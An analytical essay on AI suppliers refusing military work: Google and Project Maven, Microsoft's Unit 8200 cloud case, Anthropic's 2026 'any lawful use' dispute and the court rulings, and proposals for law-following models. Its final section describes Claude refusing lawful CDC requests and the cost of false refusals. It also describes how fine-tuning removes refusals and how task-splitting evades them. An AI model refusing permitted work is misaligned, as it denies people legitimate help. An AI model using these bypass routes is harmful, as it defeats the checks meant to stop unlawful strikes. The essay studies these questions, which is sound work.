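When a headquarters replaces analysts with bought software, it comes to depend on the company that sells it, and some of the power to refuse passes to suppliers and their engineers. The engineers usually don't know about individual targets, so they can't object to a particular warehouse as an analyst could, but their company can refuse a whole kind of work in advance. It can decline to sell, write limits into the contract, switch off a service that runs on its own computers, or train a model not to do certain tasks. Like an analyst's refusal, the company's holds up the work only if the customer can't quickly find a replacement.

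### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to help Project Maven detect vehicles and people in drone video. Most of its employees learned of this in early 2018. More than 3,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned.

Google had assured the signatories that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. They replied that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. Maven now does roughly what they predicted, since its detections feed the process that leads to a strike.

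In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Pichai also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms. The engineers had leverage because Google needed them more than it needed a small contract, and AI researchers could easily find other jobs.

The Pentagon had nine months to replace Google, and Palantir took over the work. Seven months after Google's contract ended, Maven's software identified the vehicle near Barisha that American forces then attacked. The protest may have slowed the programme a little, but nobody has shown that it prevented a strike.

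It had a longer effect on Google itself. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. In February 2025, less than seven years after making the promise, it removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from those principles. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

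### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of a vast number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, largely in a data centre in the Netherlands. The project followed a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander. Sources in the unit said officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes in Gaza.

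That May, Microsoft had said it had found no evidence of its products being used to harm people there. After the August report it ordered another review, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Its lawyers examined its business records but not the recordings, because Microsoft does not read its customers' data.

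Microsoft could therefore enforce its terms only after people inside the unit had talked to journalists. Microsoft employees had protested for months, and the company had dismissed several of them, but they could not see what the unit stored either. A supplier in this position relies on insiders who are willing to talk, and a smaller intelligence staff would have fewer of them.

The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, before Microsoft acted. The newspaper's sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, but neither Amazon nor the army confirmed this. The unit lost some tools and probably some time, but there is no sign that it lost the recordings. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military.

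### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Anthropic's model Claude was doing the text work in Maven when the company's dispute with the Pentagon began. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. The terms allowed them to use the models to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

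In autumn 2025, while the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also thought that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

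These limits were narrow. In ordinary use of Maven a person approves each target, so an officer who clicked "accept" without checking the target would probably have stayed within Anthropic's terms. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, cites Al Jazeera's report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

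Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February and gave it three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. Lin later pointed out that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing business with the company. The war with Iran began the next day, and the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support it, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

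The Pentagon's formal case rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that it had wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. If his account is accurate, some operations would have had to wait for Anthropic's answer, which would have made the company a check in the strictest sense. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in operational decisions.

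Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's tools in an operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) and the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic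 Ban* explain why the judges differed.

| | Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether the label requires bad intent | Yes | No |
| What Anthropic can do to Claude | Nothing once the Pentagon has installed it | Train restrictions into it beforehand |
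| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The two courts agreed more about the software than their rulings suggest. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could access an installed model. The D.C. Circuit relied instead on the company's control over training, so it was concerned about the next version of Claude as well as the current one.

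The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin's order against the broader ban stands. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by late November.

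Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". If so, Claude no longer does Maven's text work, though he did not mention Maven or name a replacement. He also added to his earlier account of the dispute, saying that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, but Lin's undisputed facts include only two limits by the end of the talks.

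### Who took the work

Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. Google and SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, have also made agreements with the Pentagon. Hegseth's January order suggests that these contracts contain the "any lawful use" clause.

OpenAI nevertheless says its contracts contain limits much like Anthropic's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the wording OpenAI published with its deal ruled out independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the Pentagon writes its own policy, it could loosen that limit without asking OpenAI.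 Amodei told his staff that the protections in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". He was attacking a rival that had just replaced his company, but the wording partly supports him.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both companies kept their agreements with the government. A similar protest had made Google withdraw in 2018, but by 2026 several rivals were ready to take its place, and the government had just shown what could happen to a company that refused.

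One company's refusal mostly affects which company gets the contract, because the Pentagon needs only one supplier to agree. Suppose four companies could supply a suitable model and each has an even chance of refusing some use. If they decide independently, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one refuses, but only a 6 per cent chance that all four do. A single analyst, by contrast, can expose a strike by leaking, whatever colleagues do.

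When Google and Microsoft withdrew, the work went elsewhere with at most a short delay. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's refusal prevented anything, because it is not public whether the Pentagon has used another company's model for the two things Anthropic refused. The refusal did force a public argument about both uses, and it may have encouraged OpenAI to publish its own limits.

Refusal was also expensive. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company estimates that it lost billions of dollars in business. It could absorb the loss, and raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A smaller supplier might not survive the same treatment.

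### Should a vendor or the government decide?

The government argues that the power to decide how the armed forces fight belongs to the elected president and the people he appoints. Amodei was not elected, and a company can change its terms whenever it likes. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) also describes the Pentagon's fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Claude was also built into other companies' products, so a commander might not know that a system depended on it.

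Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He presented the two limits as Anthropic's judgment about what its product could safely do, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. "Veto" is too strong a word for what Anthropic had, because Hegseth himself said that he had many other vendors, and a company that the customer can replace can withhold its own product but can't stop the operation.

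The government's strongest point is that a commander with a missile in the air should not have to phone a company in San Francisco, whose staff would know less about the situation than he does. Its argument is weaker as a defence of "any lawful use", because the law leaves so much undecided. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them, and the department can rewrite it. The department's own lawyers also decide what counts as lawful, often in secret.

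If elected officials should decide, Congress could settle both questions by statute, and neither Hegseth nor Amodei would decide alone. OpenAI says that it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses and that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone".

How far the government may punish a refusal is a separate matter. Lin accepted the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier but objected to the attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, even for work unrelated to the armed forces. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that contractors must now accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a logistics firm that won't send its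 employees into a war zone without enough protection would also be a supply chain risk. Companies, like analysts, will refuse less often if they expect a penalty.

### Could the model itself refuse?

A contract does little if the supplier can't see what the customer does. Lin found that Anthropic could neither view the Pentagon's requests to Claude nor enforce its terms by technical means. The model, however, processes every request. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes that developers build AI agents to obey a core set of laws even when the user orders otherwise. The paper is most concerned with agents that do government work, where a loyal but lawless system could carry out illegal orders. The proposal resembles a soldier's duty to disobey a plainly unlawful order.

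If an officer asked such a model to plan a strike on a building listed as "primary school, in use", the model would decline and explain why. Its refusal would concern one target, unlike a refusal by the supplier's engineers, and would take effect before the bomb fell, unlike a contract. This would not have helped at Minab, because the record described a naval base.

#### Error

Models already refuse requests they should accept. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though nobody suggested that the agency had asked for anything unlawful. Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem.

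When most requests are lawful, even a small error rate can mean that most refusals are wrong. A military model might handle 10,000 requests a day, ten of them unlawful. If it caught nine of the ten and wrongly refused 1 per cent of the rest, it would refuse about 109 requests, about 100 of them lawful. Officers would soon assume that any refusal was a mistake and override the nine correct ones too. Developers could reduce the false refusals by limiting the model to blatant cases, such as an order to fire on peaceful protesters. But most disputes over strikes are about whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and such a model would leave that judgement to people.

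#### Control

Whoever trains the model decides what it treats as unlawful. The D.C. Circuit held that a supplier "manipulates" a product when it trains the product to refuse tasks, whatever the supplier's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". A supplier can't enforce limits that it sets only by contract, but training those limits into the model gives the Pentagon stronger legal grounds to exclude the supplier.

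In principle, a model that refused only unlawful requests would be compatible with "any lawful use". The Pentagon could commission one, test it and choose the rules itself, so no vendor's opinion would be involved. But a defence secretary who set the rules could also relax them, which would defeat the purpose if he gave the unlawful order himself. The proposal gives more protection if Congress writes the requirement and someone outside the chain of command tests the model.

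#### Removal

Suppliers already adjust these limits for different customers. Claude Gov, for instance, has fewer restrictions than the public version, and its monitoring software can't intervene. Researchers have also shown that a modest amount of further training can remove most refusals from a model if they have its files. A government that ran a freely downloadable model on its own computers could do this without telling the developer. If the supplier kept the model's files to itself, the government would need the company's help, so some engineers would at least know about the change.

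An officer could also avoid a refusal by dividing up the task. The officer could ask separately which houses in a district have phones inside, what the route is between two points, and which aircraft is closest. None of these requests is unlawful, and the model may never receive any sign that someone plans to bomb a family. A model with access to the whole file would be more likely to detect the plan. It could also notify a military lawyer when it refused, so that the officer could not simply reword the request. But anyone able to remove the refusal could probably remove the notification too.
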